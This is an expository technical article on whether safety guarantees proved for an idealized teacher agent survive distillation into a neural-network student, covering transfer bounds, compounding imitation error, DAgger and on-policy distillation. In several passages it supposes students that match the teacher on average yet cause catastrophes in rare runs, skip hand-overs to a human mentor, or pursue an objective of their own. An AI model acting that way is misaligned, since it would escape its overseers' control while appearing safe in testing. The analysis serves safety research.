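# Preserving a teacher agent's safety properties when distilling it into a trained network

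## What would it mean for a student network to inherit its teacher's guarantee?

Researchers sometimes describe an agent completely in mathematics before anyone has a program that could run it. The description specifies the agent's initial beliefs, how it revises them and how it chooses actions. Mathematicians can then prove statements about its behaviour, for example that it will earn nearly as much reward as some reference policy, or that it will never be the first to cause a certain kind of accident. Such a statement, together with the assumptions it needs, is a guarantee. Many agents with strong guarantees are too slow to use, and some are impossible to compute at all. One way around this is distillation, in which engineers train a neural network, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of the mathematical agent, the teacher, and then deploy the student. However, the guarantee is proved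 for the teacher, and how much of it remains true of the student depends a good deal on what kind of statement it is.

### Agents that exist on paper

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe a typical teacher. Their agent is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which is a list of possible environments with a weight on each, and updates the weights as it makes observations. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for a reward of −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain from trying something new compared with what it could lose. Whenever the value it expects from its own best plan drops to −1 or lower, it lets a mentor choose the next action. The mentor is a human operator or another policy that the designers trust. To explore, the agent also hands over to the mentor at random, less often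 as time goes on.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a bound on this agent's regret, its shortfall against a better policy, and a safety guarantee. If the prior includes the true environment, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only about as fast as T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps so far. The safety theorem applies to any event E that a computer program can recognise. If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest such program and L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for a fixed constant C, the agent's own optimizer never brings about E before a mentor has done so. This protection depends on the mentors' behaviour, because the theorem no longer rules out E once a mentor has brought it about.

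Nobody can run this agent. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized reward maximizer, whose prior covers every environment that a program could simulate. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on mathematical theories of agents, explained in an interview with Will Petillo that some of those programs take an extreme amount of computation, others never halt, and no algorithm can determine which are which. Other teachers can be run but are slow. A predictive controller, for example, solves a constrained optimization problem before each action, which may take too long to control a fast machine.

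Another family of teachers comes from infra-Bayesianism, a learning theory meant for worlds outside the agent's hypothesis class. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which leaves parts of the world unspecified, and the agent picks the policy whose worst case within the set is best. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof-of-concept implementation, which handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes.

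The gap between such agents and working systems is a recognised research problem. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks for guarantees about agents that can run on frontier-scale hardware, so that proofs apply to real systems rather than theoretical proxies. It suggests looking for a simpler prior that makes exact planning feasible. Distillation instead leaves the teacher unchanged and does the computation once, during training, so that each later decision takes a single pass through the network.

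If the teacher is a slow planner, engineers can run it offline and train the student on its recorded answers. An incomputable predictor can't be run, but a network can still be trained to approximate it. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this with Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. They ran random programs on a universal Turing machine and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. The Bayesian mixture over the programs has the lowest average loss on such data, so reducing the loss moves a network toward the mixture without anyone having to calculate the mixture's answers. But they had to cap program length, running time and output length, so the target is a cut-down version of the ideal. The network also converges to that target only if it can represent it and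 the training procedure finds it, assumptions that Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic.

Their experiments are nevertheless encouraging. On a simpler class of sources, where an exact Bayesian predictor is available for comparison, the largest networks matched it on average over about 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols. This is evidence about prediction, but an agent must also choose actions, and Ebtekar and Cohen only suggest that existing machine-learning techniques might be adapted to their agent.

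### Measuring the distance between teacher and student

A policy, written π, is a rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability to each possible next action. A trajectory is one whole run, a sequence of observations and actions, and the horizon H is the number of steps in it. Policy and environment together fix the probability of every trajectory τ:

P(τ) = product over steps t of π(action t | history) × ν(observation t | history, action t)

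ν is the environment. P is the distribution over trajectories when the teacher acts, and Q is the distribution when the student acts. A third distribution, the training distribution, is over the situations in which training compares the student with the teacher. In behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on a fixed record, these situations come from the teacher's own runs.

Two measures of distance recur throughout the literature. Total variation distance is

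d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(τ) − Q(τ)|

with the sum over all trajectories. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no trajectory in common. KL divergence is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(τ) log (P(τ) / Q(τ))

and it is not symmetric. KL(P, Q), the forward direction when P is the teacher, averages over what the teacher does, and it becomes infinite if the student gives probability zero to something the teacher might do. KL(Q, P), the reverse direction, averages over what the student does.

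The environment's factors are the same in P and Q, so they cancel in the ratio inside the KL divergence. The forward KL divergence between whole trajectories therefore equals the sum, over steps, of the average divergence between the two policies on histories that the teacher reaches. Behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss reduces this sum. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation d is at most √(KL/2), with KL in natural-log units, so a forward divergence of 0.0002 over the entire run keeps d at or below 0.01.

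A bound on total variation at single steps is weaker than a bound on total variation between trajectories. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives this caution about its own per-step inequality. Small disagreements can add up over a run, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) recounts a standard bound in which the loss grows with the square of the horizon.

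### The transfer rule

Suppose that d between the two trajectory distributions is known. Let A be any event, meaning any set of trajectories, such as all the runs in which a vehicle leaves the road. The difference Q(A) − P(A) is the sum of Q(τ) − P(τ) over the trajectories in A. It is as large as possible when A contains exactly those trajectories that the student produces more often than the teacher. Both distributions add up to 1, so the student's total excess on those trajectories equals its total deficit on all the others. Each is half of Σ |P(τ) − Q(τ)|, which is d. Hence, for every event A,

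|Q(A) − P(A)| ≤ d.

The same reasoning applies to averages. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, the expected rewards of teacher and student differ by at most R × d. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses this property of total variation to bound the gap between an expert and its imitator.

We can apply the rule without knowing the network's architecture or how training went. The allowance d is the same for every event A, whether harmless or disastrous, and this determines which guarantees the rule can carry over.

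### What each kind of guarantee demands

Guarantees about expected payoff require the least of the student, which only has to be close to the teacher on average. If the teacher averages 90 points out of a possible 100, and d is 0.01, the student averages at least 89. If better training reduces d, the maximum loss shrinks in proportion.

Guarantees about the probability of a bad event can weaken far more in the student than guarantees about expected payoff, although the two look similar on paper. If the teacher causes a catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁹ per run and d is again 0.01, the rule allows the student a catastrophe probability of 0.010000001, about ten million times the teacher's. A better proof could not lower this limit much, because a student can come very close to it. For example, a student could copy the teacher perfectly in 99 per cent of runs and head straight for disaster in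 the other 1 per cent. Its distance from the teacher would be at most 0.01, and its expected payoff would differ from the teacher's by at most 1 per cent of the reward range, but it would cause a catastrophe in about one run in a hundred.

A real student may be far safer than that, since its errors may fall in harmless places, but the distance alone cannot rule out such a bad case. To keep the student's rate within twice the teacher's by this rule, d has to be 10⁻⁹ or less. Pinsker's inequality guarantees this if the forward KL divergence over the whole run is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testing is also difficult, because an evaluator would have to watch about three billion independent runs without seeing a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that the student's rate is below 10⁻⁹.

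Some theorems guarantee that a constraint holds in every state the agent reaches. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) proves that a predictive controller keeps the state, the control inputs and the output of the physical system within their limits at all times. The teacher's probability of a violation is therefore zero, which the transfer rule turns into d for the student. The student can keep the "at all times" guarantee only if its disagreement with the teacher has a bound that holds over every allowed input and is small enough to fit within the teacher's safety margin. The alternative is to keep running the constraint check outside the network after training.

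A regret bound describes how losses grow as the agent keeps learning, so a student with fixed weights must reproduce that learning in how it responds to a growing history. Measuring the distance between student and teacher on runs of H steps does not limit how far they differ at step H + 1. Small permanent errors also matter more for a regret bound than for payoff. If the student loses 0.001 per step and never corrects it, its cumulative loss grows in proportion to T and overtakes T^(2/3) after about a billion steps, leaving constants aside. From then on the student no longer has the teacher's growth rate, however small the loss looked in testing. As UK AISI points out, regret bounds are not strong safety statements even for the teacher, because an average-case bound still permits single errors, and in a high-stakes setting one error may be too many.

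The remaining kind of guarantee depends on how the agent reaches its decision. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem holds because the agent estimates the value of its best plan and yields to a mentor when the estimate is low. A student must therefore yield at the same moments, especially in unfamiliar situations, which the mechanism is meant to handle. The teacher's own runs are poor training data for this, because Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of safety hand-overs is finite even in an endless run. The fraction of steps with a safety hand-over therefore shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer, and a student that had never learned to yield could score almost perfectly on a long enough record. Even a student that matches the teacher's actions may not compute anything like the teacher's value estimate, and it may have an objective of its own.

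One response is to distil only part of the teacher. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network that approximates a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing the data. Ordinary code around the network then applies the safety rule by withholding an answer when the network's estimate of the added risk of harm exceeds a threshold. Training the network doesn't change this code, so the rule stays intact. However, the risk estimates are still a student's approximations, and the rule doesn't detect errors in them.

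### Rare situations under a small average error

A result for predictors shows that a student can meet one of these demands without meeting another, even when training has gone very well. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider an ideal Bayesian predictor over many environments and a second predictor whose forward KL divergence from the ideal is at most η bits in total, a pair they note can be read as teacher and student. The student's extra squared error is at most about 0.69η when averaged over environments with the prior's weights. In a single environment of prior weight w, the extra error can be as large as a constant times η/w, and they show that no better general bound exists.

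The bad case uses a deterministic environment with a weight of about one in a million, whose opening symbols almost no other environment produces. The student copies the teacher everywhere except after that opening, where it replaces the next 10,000 predictions with 50/50 guesses. Under the teacher's distribution, the opening appears about once in a million sequences, and each guess adds at most one bit of divergence, so the total divergence is at most 0.01 bits. Almost no measurement on the training distribution would detect this. Inside the rare environment, though, each guess has a squared error of one half, so the student accumulates an error of 5,000, while the teacher's total error there is at most about 14.

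Li and Teng's analysis also suggests a remedy. If designers reserve a share λ of the training data for a family of rare environments, the penalty for that family falls to the order of η/λ, however rare the family was originally. Reserving a tenth of the data would reduce a factor of a million to a factor of ten. But designers can do this only for hazards they can list and simulate, and Ebtekar and Cohen built their agent for events that no one thought to put in the data.

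## How do small copying errors grow over a long run?

In behaviour cloning, the student network learns to predict the teacher's action in each recorded situation, and nobody has to run it until training is over. But supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and a deployed student breaks this assumption because its own actions determine which situations it meets next. After one wrong action, it may be in a situation the teacher would never have reached, with no recorded example of what to do there.

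### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Take a deterministic teacher, one that always does the same thing in the same situation, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let e be the student's average probability per step of choosing a different action from the teacher, measured on situations that the teacher reaches. Until its first mistake the student has done exactly what the teacher would have done, so it errs at the rate measured in training. The chance of at least one mistake in H steps is then at most eH. In the worst case the student pays the maximum cost for the whole run whenever it makes a mistake, which adds at most H. Multiplying the two gives

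J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + eH²

where J is the expected total cost of a run.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal version that counts by the time of the first mistake. If the student errs with probability e at every step and can never undo a mistake, its first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), and it then loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is

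Σ e(1 − e)^(t−1) × (H − t + 1), summed over t from 1 to H.

With e = 0.001 and H = 1000, the student makes at least one mistake in 63 per cent of runs and loses about 368 steps on average. If it lost only the steps on which it made mistakes, the average loss would be 1 step. The bound eH² is uninformative here because it equals 1000, the full length of the run. The quadratic growth is easier to see at lower error rates. With e = 0.00001, the expected loss is about 5 steps when H is 1000 and about 20 when H is 2000.

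Mistakes that sometimes cancel out are not much better. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) quotes Kääriäinen's formula for a predictor that reads its own previous output. The formula applies to a sequence of two symbols in which one mistake inverts every later output until another mistake inverts them back. For the same e and H, it gives about 284 wrong outputs.

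A teacher that is good at recovering from trouble may not pass that skill on to the student, because if it seldom gets into trouble, its record contains few recoveries to copy. One way to collect more recoveries is to ask the teacher what to do in situations the student has reached, as Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm does.

### What a finite record can teach

The quadratic bound takes the error rate e as given, but designers usually control the number of recorded runs instead. Rajaraman and colleagues asked how the loss depends on that number. Ross and Bagnell had illustrated their bound with a problem in which a student with error rate e loses on the order of eH² steps. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves this problem perfectly after a single recorded run, so the example does not show that cloning needs much data.

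Their own analysis concerns environments with a finite number S of states. The student memorizes the teacher's action in every recorded state, so it makes mistakes only in states missing from the record. A state that the teacher visits with probability p at a given step is missing from all N runs with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds p(1 − p)^N, at most about 0.37/N, to the error rate. Summing over the states gives an error rate of order S/N and, by the quadratic bound, a loss of order SH²/N.

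Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no other method can improve on this rate in every environment, even if the learner can ask the teacher what to do in states the learner reaches itself. In a state that neither the teacher nor the learner has visited, the learner doesn't know what the teacher would do or where each action leads, and in some environments a wrong guess can ruin the rest of the run.

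An exact model of the environment reduces the loss if the teacher is deterministic. The MIMIC-MD algorithm copies the teacher on recorded states and uses the model to plan its behaviour elsewhere, so that its visits to states match the teacher's record. The loss falls to the order of SH^(3/2)/N or H√(S/N), whichever is smaller. With 100 states (S), 1000 steps (H) and a million runs (N), and leaving constants aside, the loss is about 3 steps instead of 100. This matters for distillation because engineers who copy a planner often have the model it plans with.

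### Comparing whole runs

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) give a more favourable answer for students that use one shared rule throughout a run, as neural networks normally do. They treat a whole run as a single example. We assume realizability, meaning that the set Π of candidate policies contains the teacher's exact policy, and, for simplicity, that Π is finite. Minimising logarithmic loss then selects the policy in Π that gives the recorded actions the highest probability.

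When the teacher and all the candidates are deterministic, a short argument is enough. Consider a candidate that departs from the teacher somewhere in a run with probability p. It agrees with all n recorded runs with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most exp(−pn). There are |Π| candidates, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits the whole record has

p ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / n.

H does not appear, because a longer run gives the student more chances to err but also makes a bad candidate easier to detect from the recorded runs. The student with e = 0.001 goes wrong in 63 per cent of 1000-step runs, so it would match all twenty recorded runs only about twice in a billion attempts. The quadratic bound is still correct for this student, but training with logarithmic loss would almost certainly not have selected it.

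If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, the transfer rule implies that the student loses at most pR on average. For example, if there are a million candidates, a run has 1000 steps worth up to one point each, and we accept a 1 per cent chance that the recorded runs are unrepresentative, then 20,000 recorded runs guarantee an average loss of less than one point.

Many teachers choose at random among several actions, and then no student can match every recorded action. Foster and colleagues therefore compare the two distributions over trajectories by squared Hellinger distance,

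h²(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²

which runs from 0 to 1 and reaches those limits in the same cases as total variation. (Some authors leave out the ½.) Under realizability, the policy that minimizes logarithmic loss has h² ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, whether the teacher is deterministic or not. The two cases differ in what this implies for reward:

- For a deterministic teacher, the loss is at most a constant times R × log(|Π|/δ)/n.
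- For a stochastic teacher, there is an additional term of order √(σ² × log(|Π|/δ)/n), where σ² measures how much the total reward varies because of the teacher's own random choices. The other term is as before, up to a logarithmic factor.

The extra term falls more slowly as data accumulate because the student has to estimate probabilities. If the teacher's random choices hardly affect the reward, σ² is small and so is the extra term.

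The horizon H can still enter these bounds indirectly, through R and the number of candidate policies |Π|. If every step can earn a point, R grows with H, which makes the loss linear in H. If the policy also has a separate rule for every step, there is H times as much to learn, so log |Π| is proportional to H and its product with R grows as H². Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound applies to this case, so the two results agree.

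Experiments support the main prediction. Foster and colleagues varied the horizon and the number of teacher runs in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and in an Atari game. The shortfall did not grow with the horizon in Walker2d, and it shrank slightly in the Atari game. The theory applies less certainly to their language task, in which a network completes strings of nested brackets, because longer strings can nest more deeply and may require a more complicated policy.

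The theorem also assumes that the runs are independent and that each starts afresh. Cohen (2021) points out that there was no formal guidance for imitation in environments that never restart.

### From payoff to rare events

Squared Hellinger distance, h², gives a more useful safety limit than the transfer rule based on total variation. Let A be an event that the teacher never causes. The trajectories in A have P(τ) = 0, so they alone contribute ½Q(A) to h². The student's probability of causing A, Q(A), is therefore at most 2h², which falls in proportion to 1/n even when the teacher is stochastic. Total variation can be as large as about √2 × h, so the transfer rule would give the same student a limit that falls only as 1/√n.

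To guarantee a probability of at most 10⁻⁶, designers need about two million times log(|Π|/δ) recorded runs. For a million candidates and δ = 0.01, this is about 37 million runs. Deriving the guarantee through total variation would require a million times as many.

The argument extends to teachers that cause A with a small probability P(A). By the triangle inequality,

√Q(A) ≤ √P(A) + √2 × h.

For the teacher with a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁹, Pinsker's inequality required a forward KL divergence of at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ to keep the student within twice that rate. Because the forward KL divergence is always at least 2h², the Hellinger argument gives the same guarantee at about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, a limit nearly a hundred million times larger. Reaching it through the data bound would still take more than ten billion times log(|Π|/δ) recorded runs.

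A million candidates is very few. For a network with a million parameters stored in 16 bits each, log |Π| is about 11 million, and the formula gives about 2 × 10¹³ runs to reach 10⁻⁶. This surely overstates what a real network needs, since many settings produce nearly the same policy. But designers who want a proof need a better measure of complexity than log |Π|, and good average performance in tests does not provide one.

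Realizability is harder to defend when the teacher is an idealized agent, because no network of fixed size can exactly reproduce the policy of an incomputable agent. If the best available network departs from the teacher in one run in a thousand, more data cannot make the student depart less often than that. The theorem gives no reason to think these departures are harmless, though they may well be.

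The payoff bounds also need a finite R. If designers score a catastrophe as a loss of a billion points, R rises to at least a billion, and the bound on the shortfall rises with it. If they regard the loss as unlimited, the payoff bounds give no guarantee, and they have to use the limit on the catastrophe's probability instead.

### Continuous actions

Everything so far assumes that the student can exactly match the teacher's action most of the time. This is reasonable for moves in a game or words in a text, but a motor command is a real number, so a student that outputs 0.500001 where the teacher outputs 0.5 has chosen a different action.

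*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a learner sees n exact values of an unknown function on [0, 1] whose slope never exceeds 1. It can estimate the function to within about 1/n, but in the worst case its estimate is exactly right with probability zero. If the function is a deterministic teacher's policy, the teacher and student then share no trajectories, so h² is 1 however close the estimate is. Rounding all actions to a grid makes exact agreement possible, but it introduces an error of its own, which can grow during the run.

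How fast such errors can grow is the subject of their main theorem, which applies under these conditions:

- States and actions are vectors of real numbers, and the system responds deterministically and smoothly to each action. The teacher is also deterministic and smooth.
- The system is exponentially stable both when left alone and when the teacher controls it, so the effect of any disturbance fades by a constant factor per step.
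- The learner sees n runs of the teacher but does not know how the system responds to actions. It cannot experiment with the system or question the teacher.
- The student is "simple". It has no memory or clock, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any noise it adds has the same distribution in every state.

Under these conditions there are families of problems in which some simple student achieves an error ε on the teacher's states, with ε shrinking as n grows. But for any method that returns a simple student, at least one problem in the family makes its expected extra cost in deployment at least a constant times

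min{1.05^H × ε, 1/(ML²)}

where L limits the slope of the student's policy and M its curvature. Leaving constants aside, an error of one in a million reaches order one after about 283 steps, unless it meets the cap first. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the teacher's own cost in these problems is always zero, while the student incurs a cost of this size with at least a fixed probability. The result covers offline reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning, because it depends only on the form of the student.

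Errors can explode even in a system where disturbances fade, because of the student's own feedback. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own teacher, that look identical in the recorded runs, which contain movement in only one direction. Suppose a small error pushes the student in the other direction, and the student responds with a times its displacement. With one choice of the proof's parameter, the displacement is multiplied at every step by 1.2 + a in one system and by −0.95 + a in the other. Even the best compromise, a = −0.125, makes the displacement grow by 7.5 per cent per step in both. Doing nothing at all would be safe in either system, but the student has to copy the teacher in the recorded direction, and that removes the coupling that kept the first system stable.

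In simulations of this construction, the student's error on held-out teacher data fell throughout training while its error in deployment rose. Random actions produced smaller deviations than any of the learned policies. Choosing the final network by validation loss would have selected one of the worst. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but the horizon had no visible harmful effect there. The exponential case is therefore a worst case, and it isn't clear how common it is among real machines.

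Designers who know how the system responds can avoid this growth by restricting training to students that keep the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such a student's deployment error is at most a fixed multiple of its training error, however long the run. For example, if disturbances shrink by a tenth at each step and the student's slope is at most 1, the multiple is 30 times the constant in the definition of stability. A predictive controller already plans with a model of its system, so designers can often use this remedy for its student, provided the model is accurate.

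Broader data also help. If the teacher's states are spread smoothly over a region instead of lying along a few paths, perhaps because someone added noise to its actions, the deployment error of a smooth student trained by behaviour cloning grows at most linearly with H.

More complicated students can also avoid this growth in errors. In the simulations, plain cloning did worse than diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, and action chunking, in which the student commits to several actions at a time. A student with memory could work out which system it is in from the effect of its first action. Simchowitz and colleagues show that these methods succeed on their particular construction, but they leave open when the methods work in general.

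One of these escapes looks worse for safety than for average performance. Suppose a system multiplies any displacement by either 1.1 or −1.1, and the student doesn't know which. The student can guess at random at each step. A correct guess cancels the displacement, and a wrong one multiplies it by 2.2. If the displacement starts at one millionth, nearly all runs recover within a few steps, but in about one run in 260,000 the student guesses wrong eighteen times in a row and the displacement grows past 1. The average error stays small because large errors are so rare, but a limit on the probability of an accident has to cover those rare runs.

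If the system may be unstable without control, using a complicated student is no longer enough to limit error growth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can double at every step, up to a constant limit, for any student that learns only from recorded runs, even one with memory and state-dependent randomness. In a system with at least thirty dimensions, an error of one in a million can reach order one in about twenty steps. Spreading out the teacher's data still works in this setting, because the theorem supporting that method requires only that the system be stable under the teacher's control.

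## When does asking the teacher about the student's own mistakes help?

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, fills the gaps in the teacher's record by letting the student make its mistakes during training:

1. The teacher acts for several runs and the student trains on the record, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The student acts for several runs. The teacher labels every situation the student reached with the action it would have taken there.
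3. The labelled situations join the earlier data, and a new student trains on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. At the end, the designers keep the student that does best in validation.

The teacher can also take a random share of the actions in step 2, so that weak early students don't spend their runs in irrelevant situations. The average of this share over all rounds has to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. Ross and colleagues report that letting the student take all the actions after the first round often works best.

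### From agreement to performance

Let e′ be the student's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and suppose that one wrong action never adds more than m to the total cost of a run if the teacher acts from then on. This m is the recoverability parameter, and it is small when the teacher can quickly repair any single mistake. Ross and colleagues prove that

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + mHe′.

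The proof compares runs in which the student controls the first steps and the teacher controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes who acts at only that step. If the teacher and student agree there, the cost stays the same. Otherwise it rises by at most m. After H moves the student controls the whole run, and the expected number of disagreements over those H steps is He′. The student's expected extra cost is therefore at most mHe′, which is 5 when H = 1000, e′ = 0.001 and m = 5.

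Every new student reaches different situations, so a low error on the old data does not guarantee a low e′. Ross and colleagues solve this with a result from online learning, where a learner chooses a policy in each round before it knows the loss. A no-regret algorithm has an average loss that approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. In DAgger, the loss in each round is the current student's disagreement with the teacher in the situations that this student reached. Retraining on all the data so far selects the policy with the lowest total loss over past rounds, which is a no-regret strategy if the loss is strongly convex.

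Let ε be the average error of the best single policy over all rounds. The students' average error in their own situations approaches ε, and at least one student does as well as the average. After on the order of mH rounds, up to logarithmic factors, some student therefore does worse than the teacher by at most mHε plus a constant. This student may not be the last one. The bound is weak when ε is large, which happens if no single network can match the teacher both in ordinary situations and in those that mistakes lead to. The bound also assumes strong convexity, but the loss of a neural network is not generally convex in its weights.

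Foster and colleagues restate the result in terms of data. For a deterministic teacher, a finite set Π of candidates that contains it, and n runs with the teacher's labels, a suitably configured DAgger loses at most a constant times

m × H × log|Π| / n.

Here m is the largest drop in expected reward that a single departure from the teacher can cause, so it lies between 0 and the payoff range R. The older analysis of behaviour cloning had R in place of m, so DAgger looked far better whenever mistakes were easy to repair. But cloning with logarithmic loss needs no factor of H when the same policy is used at every step. Ignoring constants, DAgger's bound is lower than that of logarithmic-loss cloning only if m is below R/H. In a run of 1000 steps worth up to one point each, any single mistake must therefore lower the expected reward by less than one point. Foster and colleagues also prove that,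 without further assumptions about the candidate policies, asking the teacher questions cannot improve on logarithmic-loss cloning, even in easy environments.

Asking the teacher about the student's mistakes adds so little because a deterministic student does what its deterministic teacher would have done until its first mistake. Student runs therefore reveal first mistakes no more often than teacher runs do. They add only the teacher's advice for the steps after a first mistake, and its value depends on how much of the loss the teacher can still recover.

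Asking the teacher about the student's own mistakes can still help if the policy has a separate rule for every step, or if the network cannot represent the teacher exactly and training has to trade some errors off against others.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Recoverability depends on the worst single action. Suppose a robot works near a staircase. Nearly all of its mistakes delay it by a second or two, but one wrong step makes it fall and lose the rest of the run. Under Foster and colleagues' definition, that step makes m as large as R, so DAgger's guarantee becomes the old quadratic one. Ross and colleagues' version is slightly more lenient because it counts only situations the student can reach, but this doesn't help a student that might reach the stairs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, note that the condition often fails in risk-sensitive environments.

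DAgger also requires a flawed student to act. If an early student has an accident in 1 per cent of its runs, collecting 1000 runs causes about ten accidents. This doesn't matter in a simulator, which engineers who distil a planner often have, but it does for real machines, live computer systems and any hazard that the simulator leaves out. Student runs also do little to uncover hazards that the environment seldom presents. A hazard that appears once in a million runs is as rare in the student's data as in the teacher's.

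Several DAgger variants reduced accidents in training by giving control back to the teacher. In some, such as HG-DAgger, a human supervisor decided when to take over. SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, published between 2017 and 2022, instead used an automatic test based on signs such as how unfamiliar or risky a situation seemed. According to Liu and colleagues, these tests were heuristics without theoretical guarantees, and their settings were hard to tune.

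Liu and colleagues' replacement, AdapMen, uses the teacher's own estimate of the damage. The teacher takes over when the student's proposed action would lower the expected reward by more than a threshold c. If δ is the fraction of steps on which this happens and e is the student's error rate on the situations stored at takeovers, the final student loses at most

cH + δeH².

The first term is the loss from ignoring small mistakes, and the second is the quadratic bound multiplied by δ. With H = 1000, e = 0.001, c = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 20 points, whereas the quadratic bound alone gives 1000. Liu and colleagues show that a good threshold makes the loss nearly linear in H without any assumption about recoverability, provided that large losses from single actions are exponentially rare. An unlikely but enormous loss, such as a fall down the stairs, breaks this condition.

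AdapMen suits planners, which often compute the value of each action anyway. But the teacher's takeovers protect only the training runs. To get the same protection after deployment, designers have to keep running the slow teacher that distillation was supposed to replace.

### The same idea for language models

Engineers now train language models with a close relative of DAgger called on-policy distillation. The student generates a response to a prompt, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in the response. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method differs from DAgger mainly in that the teacher returns probabilities instead of one action, and training normally uses fresh responses instead of an accumulated collection. To save memory, many implementations compare the probabilities of only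 the token the student generated, and use log(teacher's probability / student's probability) as its reward.

On-policy distillation often outperforms cloning in practice, which is puzzling given Foster and colleagues' result. A large student–teacher gap could explain this by violating realizability, but the advantage also appears when the teacher and student have the same architecture. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes another explanation, in which the available teacher is a noisy copy of a better one. At each step, the noisy teacher follows the clean teacher with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. The student learns from the noisy teacher, but the goal is to match the clean one.

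First suppose that the student has only recorded runs, that the designers know η and the noise distribution, and that the clean teacher and all the candidates are deterministic. Cloning with a correction for the noise then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ (δ is again the allowed chance of failure),

h² ≤ C × (1 + η) × (1 − η)^(−H−2) × log(|Π|/δ) / n

where h² is the squared Hellinger distance between the runs of the clean teacher and those of the student, and C is a constant. In a run of 1000 steps, noise of 1 per cent multiplies the required data by about 24,000, and noise of 5 per cent multiplies it by about 2 × 10²². Sriraman and colleagues prove that in some environments with only three actions, every method that learns from recorded runs needs exponentially many of them.

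The exponential factor arises because few of the teacher's runs are free of mistakes. If the teacher makes a mistake at each step with probability η, a run of H steps has none with probability (1 − η)^H. If one mistake changes everything after it, the recorded runs contain hardly any late situations on the correct path. A student that acts for itself can follow the correct path and ask the noisy teacher at every step. A mistake by the teacher then affects only that answer, not the rest of the run, and the student can identify the right answer by asking repeatedly.

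Sriraman and colleagues turn this into two algorithms. The first, NAIL, gives a weight to each candidate policy, lets the weighted mixture act, and raises the weights of candidates that predict the noisy teacher's answers well. With known noise it works for any clean teacher in Π, deterministic or not, and after n runs the expected h² is at most a constant times

(H / (1 − η)) × √(log|Π| / n).

The number of runs needed for a given h² therefore grows with H² instead of exponentially. The second algorithm, NAILGUN, doesn't need to know the noise, but the clean teacher must be deterministic. Let α be an upper limit on η, and let ρ be the highest probability that the noise gives to any single action. If α(1 + ρ) is below 1, the expected h² is at most a constant times

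log|Π| / ((1 − α(1 + ρ))² × n)

with no dependence on H at all.

The two rates require very different numbers of runs for the same safety guarantee. If the clean teacher never causes a particular accident, the student causes it with probability at most 2h². For runs of 1000 steps with 5 per cent noise, and ignoring constants, NAIL's bound guarantees an expected accident probability of one in a million after about 4 × 10¹⁸ × log|Π| runs. NAILGUN's bound gives the same guarantee after about 3 × 10⁶ × log|Π| runs, even if α is 0.2, provided ρ is about 0.01.

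These theorems concern random errors, but many of a teacher's flaws are systematic. If the errors always fall on the same wrong action, ρ is 1 and NAILGUN requires α to be below one half. A teacher that gives the same wrong answer every time in some situation will pass it on however often the student asks. A planner that estimates values from random simulations is in between, because its mistakes vary from one call to the next but cluster where two actions look almost equally good.

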